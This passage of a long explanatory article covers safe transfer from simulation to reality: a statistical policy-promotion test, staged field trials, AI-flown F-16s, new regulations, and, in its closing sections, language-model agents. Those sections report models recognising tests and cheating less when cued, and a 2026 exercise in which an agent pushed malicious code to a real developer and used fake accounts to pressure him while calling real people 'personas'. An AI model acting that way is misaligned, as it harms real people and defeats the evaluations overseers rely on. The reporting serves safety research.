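where c_t is the cost at step t, γ the discount factor, π the baseline and π̃ the candidate. The fraction compares how likely each policy is to choose the recorded action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The weight of a cost includes only actions up to that step, because later actions can't have caused it. Dejavu clips every weight at ρ_max, so that no single run can dominate. It stops at step H and adds an allowance for later costs, γᴴc_max/(1 − γ), where c_max is the highest cost of one step. If the weights never exceed ρ_max, the average of X plus this allowance is at least the candidate's expected cost.

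Dejavu then calculates an upper bound on the average of X from a betting argument. In the simplest case, each run has a result Y of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A gambler starts with one pound and bets that the collision rate is below some value m. Each run multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1+\lambda\,(m-Y),$$

where λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the run. The gambler gains a little after each safe run and loses much more after a collision. If the true rate is m or higher, the game is at best fair. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, states that in such a game the chance of ever turning one pound into 20 is at most 5%. If the gambler does reach 20 pounds, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below m.

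With m = 1% and the largest allowed bet, the gambler reaches 20 pounds after 299 safe runs, which agrees with the 3/n rule. But a single collision would lose all the money. Dejavu limits the bet to half that size, so a collision only halves the money. The gambler then needs 595 runs without a collision, and about 138 more for each collision.

Because the word "ever" in the theorem covers every run, engineers can check the result after each one and stop as soon as it is good enough, without increasing the error rate. This solves the problem of the repeated batches. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

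For the weighted costs, Dejavu divides X by its highest possible value, so that the results also lie between 0 and 1. It promotes the candidate, which means that the candidate replaces the baseline, once

$$U_n+\frac{\gamma^{H}c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\ell ,$$

where U_n is the upper bound on the average of X after n runs and ℓ is the cost limit. Until then, the baseline stays in control and collects more records. The test refuses the candidate when the data budget runs out, or earlier if a pass looks unlikely. An early refusal can waste a good candidate, but it can't make the system less safe.

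### A budget for unlimited updates

Dejavu also limits the chance of ever promoting an unsafe policy, however many it tests. In the experiments, this limit was 7.5%. Dejavu divides it into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which never add up to more than the whole, and assigns the next share to each new baseline. It uses part of that share for the first test against the new baseline and reserves the rest for later candidates in case the first one fails.

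With an error budget of 7.5%, the first test is allowed a 1.88% chance of being wrong. If the candidate fails, the next test is allowed 0.94%, and the one after that 0.31%. These tests can reuse the same records because Dejavu sets their error rates before the baseline collects any.

If the first test promotes its candidate, Dejavu adds that test's 1.88% error allowance to the next test's, which becomes 2.71%. This recycling is sound whether or not the promoted policy is safe. If it is safe, the test made no harmful error and its allowance is still available. If it is unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and later errors don't affect it. After a long series of promotions, the permitted error rate per test approaches about 4.8% instead of shrinking to zero, so later tests don't need more and more data.

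The starting policy needs its own evidence of safety. Tangri and Calliess allow a 2.5% chance that it is unsafe. With this allowance, the whole system should have at least a 90% chance of never running an unsafe policy.

### Why a poor simulator costs data but not safety

The simulator only proposes candidates, and the test uses no simulated costs, so a poor simulator can't make an unsafe candidate look better in the baseline's records. An unsafe candidate can pass only if the sample is unlucky, and the test's error rate limits how often that happens. If a useless simulator proposed thousands of candidates, the test would refuse many of them, but its guarantee would still hold.

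A poor simulator is still expensive. The amount of data a test needs depends on the candidate's slack, which is roughly the difference between the cost limit and the candidate's real cost. If the simulator is too optimistic, a candidate that seems comfortably safe may have little slack in reality, or none. Ignoring the small allowance for late costs, the average number of runs before a promotion is at least

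$$2\ln\!\frac1{\alpha}\cdot\frac{w-\ell}{s},$$

where α is the test's permitted error rate, w is the highest possible value of X and s is the slack. In one of the experiments, w was about 272 and the cost limit was 5. With the first test's error rate of 1.88%, a candidate with a real cost of 3 needs at least 1,060 runs on average, and one with a cost of 4 needs twice as many. The experiment allowed 1,024 new runs per test, so the first test would usually refuse both candidates even though both are safe.

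A large variance in the weights raises the number further, so Dejavu penalises candidates in training for differing too much from the baseline. This reduces the number needed for each test, but the policy can improve only in small steps.

### Three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess ran Dejavu on three tasks. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a two-legged runner has to move as fast as possible but incurs a cost whenever it exceeds 3.21 metres per second. In PointGoal, a robot has to reach a target without entering any of 16 hazardous areas. In IcyLake, the agent has to cross a grid of 16 squares while avoiding icy ones. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds, drawing the target environment's physical values anew for each seed.

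The "production" environments were also simulators, which differed from the training simulators in a few parameters chosen to make training too optimistic. In the first two tasks, for example, the motors were 10 to 30% stronger in production than in training, and PointGoal also delayed every command by one step. In IcyLake, moves succeeded 30 to 40% of the time instead of 50%. The experiments therefore test Dejavu under changes of this kind, but not on a physical robot.

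| Method | How it updates the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimization (CPO) | Trains directly in the target environment | Highest reward, but frequently over the cost limit |
| SPiDR | Trains in varied simulators and deploys without a test | Safe, but with less reward than Dejavu |
| High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI) | Proposes and tests candidates using the baseline's records | Safe, but hardly improved |
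| Dejavu | Trains in a simulator and tests on the baseline's records | Safe within its permitted error rate, with the most reward among the safe methods |

CPO's result is unsurprising because CPO limits only how far each update may exceed the cost limit. The comparison with SPiDR is harder to judge. SPiDR officially used no production data, but the researchers chose its penalty weight by trying four or five values in production environments and didn't count those trials. Dejavu used the same test settings in all three tasks, apart from the amounts of data. It used an average of 9.57 million production steps in HalfCheetahVelocity, which would take a robot 53 hours at fifty decisions a second.

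Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm the 90% guarantee by counting failures. Even if no seed ever produced an unsafe policy, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 14%.

### Whether the premises hold

The guarantee requires that weights never exceed ρ_max, which was about 2.7 in all three tasks. Clipping larger weights lowers the estimated cost, which can make an unsafe agent appear safe. Engineers can detect clipping because the average weight should be exactly 1 at every step. After clipping, the average was 0.80 in HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 in PointGoal and 0.98 in IcyLake, so none of the experiments met the guarantee's requirement.

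According to the paper's bound, an average weight of 0.80 at every step could make the cost estimate too low by up to 20, when the limit was 5. The error would be that large only if clipped runs had the maximum cost throughout, which is unlikely. Even so, the theorem does not guarantee the policies' good record in these tasks, which is an experimental finding. Clipping the weight of each action separately would be worse, because in its usual form this leaves out all the cost that the candidate adds to the baseline's.

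Another reason the published rule doesn't fit IcyLake is that no candidate could ever pass it. Runs last 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, so the formula's allowance for later costs is 36.6, while the limit is 1.4. The researchers presumably left the allowance out because episodes end after 100 steps.

Dejavu also assumes that engineers never use the current baseline's records or test results to train or choose a candidate. This conflicts with the usual practice of correcting the simulator after each deployment. If engineers correct the simulator with the same records that the test uses, the next candidate is no longer independent of its test. To keep it independent, they would have to correct the simulator with separate records.

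The recorded runs must be independent, start from the same mix of situations and follow the same dynamics. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many real systems run continuously without resets and change over time. This especially weakens the lifetime guarantee, because an unlimited sequence of updates is most useful over years of operation. In that time, a policy that passed on summer records may be unsafe in winter, and the budget doesn't account for this risk.

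The need for a safe starting policy brings back the circular problem. In two of the three tasks, the researchers trained the starting policy in the simulator with a stricter cost limit, then tested it by running it in the production environment. On a real robot, somebody would have to supervise those runs, as the next section describes.

### Rare catastrophes

Even if every premise holds, the guarantee only limits expected cost. In HalfCheetahVelocity, the highest possible cost of a run is about 100 and the limit on expected cost is 5. A policy that incurs no cost in 96% of runs and the maximum in the other 4% has an expected cost of about 4, so it counts as safe. That may be acceptable for a speed limit, but not if the maximum cost represents a fatal crash.

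Engineers could assign a much higher cost to a catastrophe than to a minor violation. But if the highest cost per step becomes 1,000 times larger and the limit stays the same, w also grows by a factor of 1,000, and the minimum number of runs grows at least as much. Engineers could instead set a separate limit for catastrophes, such as one in 100,000 runs. The 3/n rule then requires about 300,000 runs without a catastrophe, and importance sampling usually requires more because of the weights.

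If a baseline has had no catastrophe in 10,000 runs, its catastrophe rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. With weights of up to 2.7, a candidate's rate could be 2.7 times the baseline's. If three candidates in a row were each promoted to be the next baseline, the risk could rise about twentyfold, and every candidate could still pass as long as its average cost stayed within the limit.

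## Staged field trials and renewed checks after a change

The first policy to run in the target environment has no baseline whose records engineers could use to assess its safety. They therefore limit the possible harm by increasing the policy's exposure in stages.

### From the test bench to wider release

For the car, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What it can newly reveal | What should allow the next stage |
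|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop: the car's real computer drives a simulated car | Delays, overload and lost messages in the real electronics | The policy still passes its simulated tests, and the emergency stop works |
| Restricted trial: a real car on a track, then on a few streets, with a human ready to take over | Real grip and sensor errors and, on the streets, the reactions of real drivers | The measured gap stays within the assumed bound, and takeovers are rare |
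| Limited release: ten cars without a driver in one district | What happens when nobody corrects the policy | The collision rate in that district is below the limit, with a stated confidence |
| Wider release: a thousand cars in several cities | Rare events, new places and changes in how people treat the cars | No further stage, but monitoring continues |

Test bench and track results, however good, are the same for Calm Street and Nervous Street. The results can differ only once the car drives among real people.

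A restricted trial can expose a fault while its consequences are still small. At 5 metres per second, the car needs 1.6 metres to stop on a dry road and 3.1 on a wet one, compared with 25 and 50 at 20 metres per second. A slow trial therefore reveals the weak braking with an overrun of only 1.6 metres, and engineers can correct the environment model before anyone drives faster. Some faults, such as a blurred camera image, appear only at higher speeds, so engineers also have to raise the speed in steps. Curcio and colleagues enlarge their region of starting states in much the same way, but inside a simulator.

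Limited release reduces the harm from faults that the trials missed. If a fault causes a collision on one drive in a thousand and each car makes 20 drives a day, a thousand cars will have about 20 collisions on the first day, while ten cars will have about one every five days. Ten cars can also complete in 15 days the 3,000 collision-free drives that would support a limit of one in a thousand. But they would take 500 days on average to encounter a fault that causes a collision once in 100,000 drives, while a thousand cars would take five. The rarest faults therefore appear during wider release. Because all the cars run the same network, the first frosty morning can cause the same mistake across a city, so the operator needs a way to stop the whole fleet quickly.

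### What a takeover conceals

A human who can take over makes a trial safer but its results harder to interpret. If the car completes 3,000 drives with no collisions and 12 takeovers, the policy might have had anywhere from 0 to 12 collisions without the driver, and 12 would be four times a limit of one per 1,000 drives. Engineers can cautiously count every takeover as a collision, or they can replay the 12 situations in a simulator, but then the result depends on the simulator again.

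Many takeovers will be unnecessary, because a driver can't wait to see whether the policy will brake. At 20 metres per second, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react has to start reacting 55 metres from an obstacle, although a policy that brakes at 25 metres would also stop in time on a dry road. A driver who has sat through hundreds of uneventful drives may also react too late when a takeover is needed.

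### A small drone, from simulator to laboratory

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports results from several steps in testing a four-rotor drone that had to fly past obstacles. After training the policy in one simulator, the researchers ran it unchanged in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, with PX4, the autopilot software that the real drone also used. The penalty for deviating from the desired velocity differed by only 13.2%. But the drone's deepest intrusion into an obstacle's boundary rose from an average of 0.1 millimetres to 18.8 millimetres, and reached 97.1 millimetres in the worst of 100 flights.

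The researchers suggest training with slightly enlarged obstacles to allow for this difference. A margin of 10 centimetres would have covered all 100 flights, which gives 95% confidence that it would cover at least 97% of similar flights in Gazebo.

They then flew the same policy on a real drone through a tenth of the test cases, and the drone never intruded on an obstacle. A combined measure of how well the drone respected its constraints (lower is better) was 0.836 in the real flights, 0.863 in Gazebo and 0.669 in the training simulator. On this measure, Gazebo, the intermediate step, predicted the real result much better than the training simulator did.

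After ten flights without an intrusion, the true rate could still be as high as 26% of flights, at 95% confidence. The drone also got its position partly from Vicon, a camera system installed around the flight area. The flights therefore couldn't test how the policy handles the larger position errors of satellite navigation, and an outdoor trial would need its own restrictions.

### Learned agents in fighter aircraft

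The US Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency, have spent several years moving AI agents from simulated dogfights into real F-16s, replacing something simulated with something real at each step.

In August 2020, an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The first flights followed in December 2022 on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. Because the opponents and weapons were simulated, the agents had to cope with real flight dynamics but ran no risk of hitting an opponent.

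The AI agents flew an F-16 with a safety pilot on board to take control if necessary. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, as reporting no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The programme had planned an intermediate stage with smaller aircraft. Skipping it saved a year or more but made the programme rely more on the safety pilot. A small aircraft is cheaper to lose, but it flies differently from an F-16, so engineers would have had to measure the gap between simulation and real flight again on the full-size jet.

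The X-62A first flew against real opponents, F-16s with human pilots, in 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose encounters. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot can't wait until the aircraft are that close to find out whether the agent will turn away, so any intervention has to come at a limit set much further out. During these dogfights, the pilots never used the switch that disengages the agent.

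In April 2026, the agents also had to use a real sensor, steering the X-62A towards airborne targets with live readings from an infrared pod. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* also describes a parallel programme that tested software rules that keep an agent within limits set by its users. Engineers completed the ground tests for both programmes within three months.

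The latest step was to use standard aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July 2026 that an agent was flying an F-16 fitted with a conversion kit called VENOM. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents at once, so the agents' effects on each other could also cause failures.

### What the announcements leave open

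Almost everything public about these flights comes from officials' statements. The announcements contain no flight data, no measure of the "differences" of 2022, and no count of how often an automatic safeguard intervened. Nobody outside the programme can therefore judge whether the differences were small errors in speed or manoeuvres that would have been dangerous near a real opponent. It is also unclear from the 2022 announcements whether the developers trained the agents by reinforcement learning.

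D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that the April 2026 tests produced 27 intercepts in eight flights, but does not give the number of attempts. Even if every attempt succeeded and the attempts were independent, the failure rate could be as high as 10.5%, with 95% confidence. The flights show that a team can put learned agents into a fighter aircraft in careful steps, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the agents would fail without a pilot on board.

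### Updating an agent between flights

An official quoted by AFRL said the team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours, without safety problems. The official credited the X-62A's safety trip system, which is separate from the agent. In some cases, engineers swapped one agent's software for another's in minutes.

This is reasonable because the safety pilot and the trip system, like a shield, don't depend on the agent's weights. Every flight therefore adds to the evidence about these safeguards, but each version of the agent may fly only once or twice. In the 2023 campaign, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. If a single unchanged version had made 21 independent flights without a takeover, engineers could have concluded that it needs a takeover on fewer than 13% of flights, but they can't conclude this about the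 final version because the software changed during the campaign.

Flight data can also make the next agent worse if all the flights went well. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows how this can happen with a four-legged robot, the ANYmal D. The researchers trained neural networks to act as simulators, using 10,000 rows of recorded data that contained no falls. The networks predicted new recordings accurately. Walking policies trained in them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes simulated by the networks, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator.

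The networks had learned almost nothing about falling from the recordings. The recordings also contained only 21 different velocity commands, and just 12.8% of the commands used to train the policies were close to one of these. Training then led the policies into states far from any in the recordings, where the networks were wrong. A careful field trial produces similarly limited data, because its safeguards prevent failures. Engineers who want to use such a trial to improve a simulator need to record the recoveries as well, and may have to provoke some stumbles under controlled conditions.

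### Changes that void earlier evidence

Changing the network's weights most clearly requires new checks, because the count of collision-free drives restarts from zero. Evidence that doesn't depend on the network, such as a measurement of tyre grip, remains valid. Dejavu can also reuse the old policy's records to test the new policy within a single error budget.

New hardware can have the same effect even when the weights are unchanged, as Hughes found when the same policy controlled a rigid and a compliant gripper. Engineers can also change how the X-62A handles by programming it to imitate other aircraft, such as the MQ-20 drone. A successful test in this mode is evidence about the real drone only if the imitation is accurate in the manoeuvres the agent chooses.

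Because parts wear gradually, there is no obvious date on which the safety evidence stops being valid. If a safety proof assumes braking of at least 7 m/s², and new brakes deliver 8 m/s² but lose 0.1 each month, the assumption becomes false after ten months. A monitor must compare measured braking with the 7 m/s² in the proof, because comparing each month with the last would show only a small change each time.

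Engineers can sometimes reuse earlier test results when an agent moves to a new site. If they recorded collisions separately for dry and wet roads, they can recalculate the overall collision rate for a rainier city by giving the wet-road rate more weight. This works only if the new city has no important conditions that the old one lacked. For example, records from a city without trams can't show how a car behaves around trams.

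The most difficult change to deal with is one that the agent itself causes. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car on one drive in 100, and the car hits the pedestrian in one of every 1,000 such encounters. This gives one collision per 100,000 drives. Once people have learned that the car always seems to stop, they may step out on one drive in five, which would raise the rate to one collision per 5,000 drives even though the policy, the car and the streets have not changed. Pedestrians can learn this only after meeting many such cars, so a small trial will miss the effect. An opponent in air combat would go further and deliberately look for the agent's weaknesses.

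### Agents that keep learning

An agent that learns during operation changes its own weights, so earlier evidence about its behaviour may no longer apply. It also has to make mistakes to learn. *SafeExplorer* (2026) argues that the number of falls limits training on a real robot, since each fall can damage the machine. Its method hands control to a recovery policy whenever the robot leaves a cautiously chosen safe region. The recovery policy takes over far more often than the robot would have fallen, but most of these interventions do no harm.

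As with a post-shield, the agent learns incorrectly if training credits it with the recovery policy's actions. *SafeExplorer* corrects for this, but its experiments ran in simulation and used far more data than a single robot could collect.

Another approach is to give each run a cost budget. Say the budget is 5, the agent has incurred a cost of 2, its next action can cost at most 1, and a fallback policy could then finish the run at a cost of at most 2. The agent may try the action, because the total can't exceed 5. If finishing the run might cost 3 instead, the fallback has to take over now. A policy trained in a simulator can serve as the fallback, and real data can tighten the estimate of its cost, giving the agent more freedom over time. But the first estimate has to be a true upper limit in the target environment, which the simulator alone can't establish.

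An agent can also do most of its learning beforehand. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) train an agent on many related tasks so that it needs less experience in a new one. They aim to keep it from breaking any constraints while it adapts. The approach is most promising when the possible tasks are few or similar, since the agent then needs little data to tell them apart. The experiments used grid worlds, in which an agent moves from square to square. Such a guarantee depends on the new task belonging to the family of tasks the agent trained on, and driving on a real road may fall outside that family.

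### What the rules require

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved rules for self-driving cars. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials in real traffic. They must show that their simulators are credible, and the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. After release, they must keep monitoring and reporting its performance, and every car must carry a safety data recorder.

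UN Regulation 185, which governs the approval of such vehicles, can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, although the report expected the rules to take effect within about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do.

The rules leave much to the manufacturer. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe them as relying less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on company procedures, monitoring in use and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a parallel draft UN regulation, adds that manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant events and use what they learn to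 revise their list of hazards. This approach suits a technology whose failures are hard to predict, but two manufacturers could put forward very different numbers of test drives, and the authorities would have to judge whether each is enough.

Regulators are still working out what to measure. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on early warning signs of crashes, based on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such indicators are useful because near misses are more common than crashes. However, the recordings are of human drivers, and a learned policy may crash even when it is far from the vehicle ahead.

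Regulators have not settled how to treat software updates. The Netherlands proposed auditing how a company develops and changes its AI, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would save time, but the evidence for each new network would depend on how well the company tests it. The US road safety agency is revising voluntary guidance, and its consultation runs until July 2027.

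The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles provide for criteria to assess simulator results and for manufacturers to report data from actual use. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, under a plan they write themselves. The Act applies to cars and aircraft mainly through the separate rules for those industries.

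The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build these specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it would at first limit how critical an AI system's task may be, and it would bar safety-related systems from learning continuously. Developers could still use flight data to retrain an agent on the ground, but the retrained agent would be a new version that needs its own evidence before it flies.

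## Language-model agents trained in sandboxes

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to carry out tasks on a computer. The agent writes a command, known as a tool call, reads the result and writes the next command. It practises in artificial environments called sandboxes. A sandbox might hold a copy of a software project with a fault to repair, and the agent receives a reward if the program then works. After release, the same agent changes real software, uses real accounts and writes to real people.

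In robotics terms, the language model is the policy, the text it reads is the observation, a tool call is the action, and the sandbox is the simulator.

### Four parts of the gap

An agent's results in real use can differ from its results in a sandbox. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) group the causes under four elements of a Markov decision process: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds (the transition) and how the result is scored (the reward).

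In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how much each element matters by altering 199 tool-use tasks in 22 ways and giving them to 21 models. Many of the alterations were based on faults reported by users of real agent software.

| Part of the gap | Example | Typical fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The user mistypes a word | Under 5 percentage points |
| Action | Two tools have the same name | 10 to 20 points |
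| Transition | The first tool call times out | About 30 points |
| Reward | A tool's name suggests that it is cheap, but its description lists a higher cost | About 40 points |

Typing errors are a mild form of the observation gap, and a change of language harms performance more. In a study that Liu and colleagues cite, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% for requests in English to 28.5% for requests in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose the right tool but copied Chinese words into fields that required English. All five models that Liu and colleagues list made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, so poor knowledge of Chinese is unlikely to be the main cause.

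The 30-point fall for transitions applies when the first tool call always fails. If only 1% of calls failed in real use, the same weakness would lower accuracy on such tasks by about 0.3 points. The reward figure depends partly on how one classifies the changes. Zhou and colleagues altered tool names and descriptions, which the agent reads, so one could also count these changes as an observation gap.

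Larger models were not reliably better. LoopTool-32B solved 77.9% of the unaltered tasks and the smaller LoopTool-8B solved 71.4%. With the misleading names and descriptions, LoopTool-32B solved 27.0% and LoopTool-8B solved 28.5%. All 21 models are much weaker than the best agents of late 2026, so these results may not show how large the gap is today.

Zhou and colleagues also tried domain randomization, training a small model on altered tasks. Its accuracy fell by 23.1 points after a failed call, compared with 31.5 points for a model trained on unaltered tasks, although neither model's training included failed calls. The researchers attribute the smaller drop to persistence, because the model gave up less often. But the benchmark gives full credit for retrying even after an authentication error. In real use, that error may mean that the agent lacks permission, in which case retrying is a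 safety problem.

### Premises that no longer hold

Proofs, shields and model monitors for a car rely on an environment model with a few variables, such as speed, distance and braking. A language-model agent's environment includes every program it can run, every website it can reach and everyone it can write to, and nobody has a trusted model of how all of these will respond.

Engineers also lack a complete list of unsafe states. They can define a collision with a formula, but whether a command is harmful often depends on its context. Deleting a folder is harmless if it contains temporary files, but not if it contains the only copy of a company's accounts. A shield can therefore enforce only narrow rules, such as blocking all connections to the internet.

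Statistical tests also fail because the mix of tasks changes as users find new uses for an agent and give harder tasks to more capable agents. Three thousand successful repairs of small programs are weak evidence about an agent that now runs a company's payroll. Importance sampling helps little because it works poorly on long runs, and an agent may write thousands of words during a task.

### Agents that can recognise a test

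Suppose an agent handles files carefully whenever its task mentions a file called "solution.py" and carelessly otherwise. If every test mentions that file, the agent will get the same results in ten thousand tests as an agent that is always careful. More such tests would measure its failure rate on tasks that mention the file more precisely, but would give no information about other tasks. The argument is the same as for Calm Street and Nervous Street, except that the unknown is now the agent's behaviour. Even a sandbox that reproduced real software perfectly would mislead engineers if all its tasks mentioned the file.

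Ordinary tests contain many cues that distinguish them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified as tests 98.9 to 100% of the records from ordinary tests, depending on the kind of test, and 5.38% of those from real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py".

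Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as intended (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's assessment in November 2026 found that the model expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic expects this to make the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's report on the release (November 2026).

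How often a model says it suspects a test doesn't show how often it could recognise one, or how much recognition changes its actions. A model may mention that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway, or it may recognise a test without mentioning it. In Williams and colleagues' alignment tests, GPT-5.2 voiced awareness of being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, although a copy of the model could identify nearly all of them as tests.

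Anthropic also looked for signs of test awareness inside the network. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic connected this awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how, or how much, the choices changed. Testers need a model to behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, and a model that often suspects one could still do so.

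Researchers can measure the effect by adding or removing a cue while keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models to cheat. The cue was one added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. It reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

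This is direct evidence that Fable 5.2's behaviour changed, but it comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line may also have acted as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. The task was artificial even without the line, so 34% is not an estimate of cheating in real use. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost no runs on most of the other tasks that peralice and colleagues had designed as traps. It did cheat on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have an exploitable flaw.

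### The July 2026 incident

A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may also behave worse, because nobody seems to be at risk. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, which had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI found that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. There were 19 such actions in total, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. It acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

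UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

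The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, its standard practice at the time, and had switched off the safeguards against misuse for hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that nobody had told the agents to avoid the internet. The institute says these conditions don't reflect commercial use, so nine in 43 is not a failure rate for ordinary customers. But the exercise did put an agent in a simulator and the real world at once, and the agent confused the two. Mythos 5 called the real people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

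### Replaying the incident with better information

If Mythos 5 had misunderstood the situation, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the run. In long tasks, software periodically condenses the agent's history into a summary, from which the agent continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. In the replays, another program generated fake results for every tool call, so nothing reached the internet.

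With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. But with only about four additions, it already answered more than half the time, when the researchers stopped it and asked about the situation, that the attack was outside the task and would harm a real person. A summary section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" prevented most attacks, but Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 replays. Five other models also often continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm real people. Asking an agent what it considers harmful is therefore a poor substitute for observing it during a long task.

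Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the date was 2026, although the model had been in use since June of that year. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this motivated reasoning, as does Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also blames a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

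Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that helps to complete tasks, whether or not it is true, but their evidence for this is indirect. Sandboxes could plausibly contribute. Everyone in a sandbox is simulated, so an agent that always assumes this is never wrong in training and loses no reward for it. The same assumption is dangerous in real use, and models sometimes make it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic from actual use contained reasoning about being in a simulation.

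They also built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to find out how common such attacks are. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
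| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring because a more capable agent might overcome the obstacles that stopped GPT-5.5. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently with real ones.

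Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the tests more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it correctly identified the purpose in 45% when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. To settle this, researchers would need scenarios that the newer models don't recognise as tests, or pairs of scenarios that differ only in the cue that suggests a test.

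### Tests built from real usage

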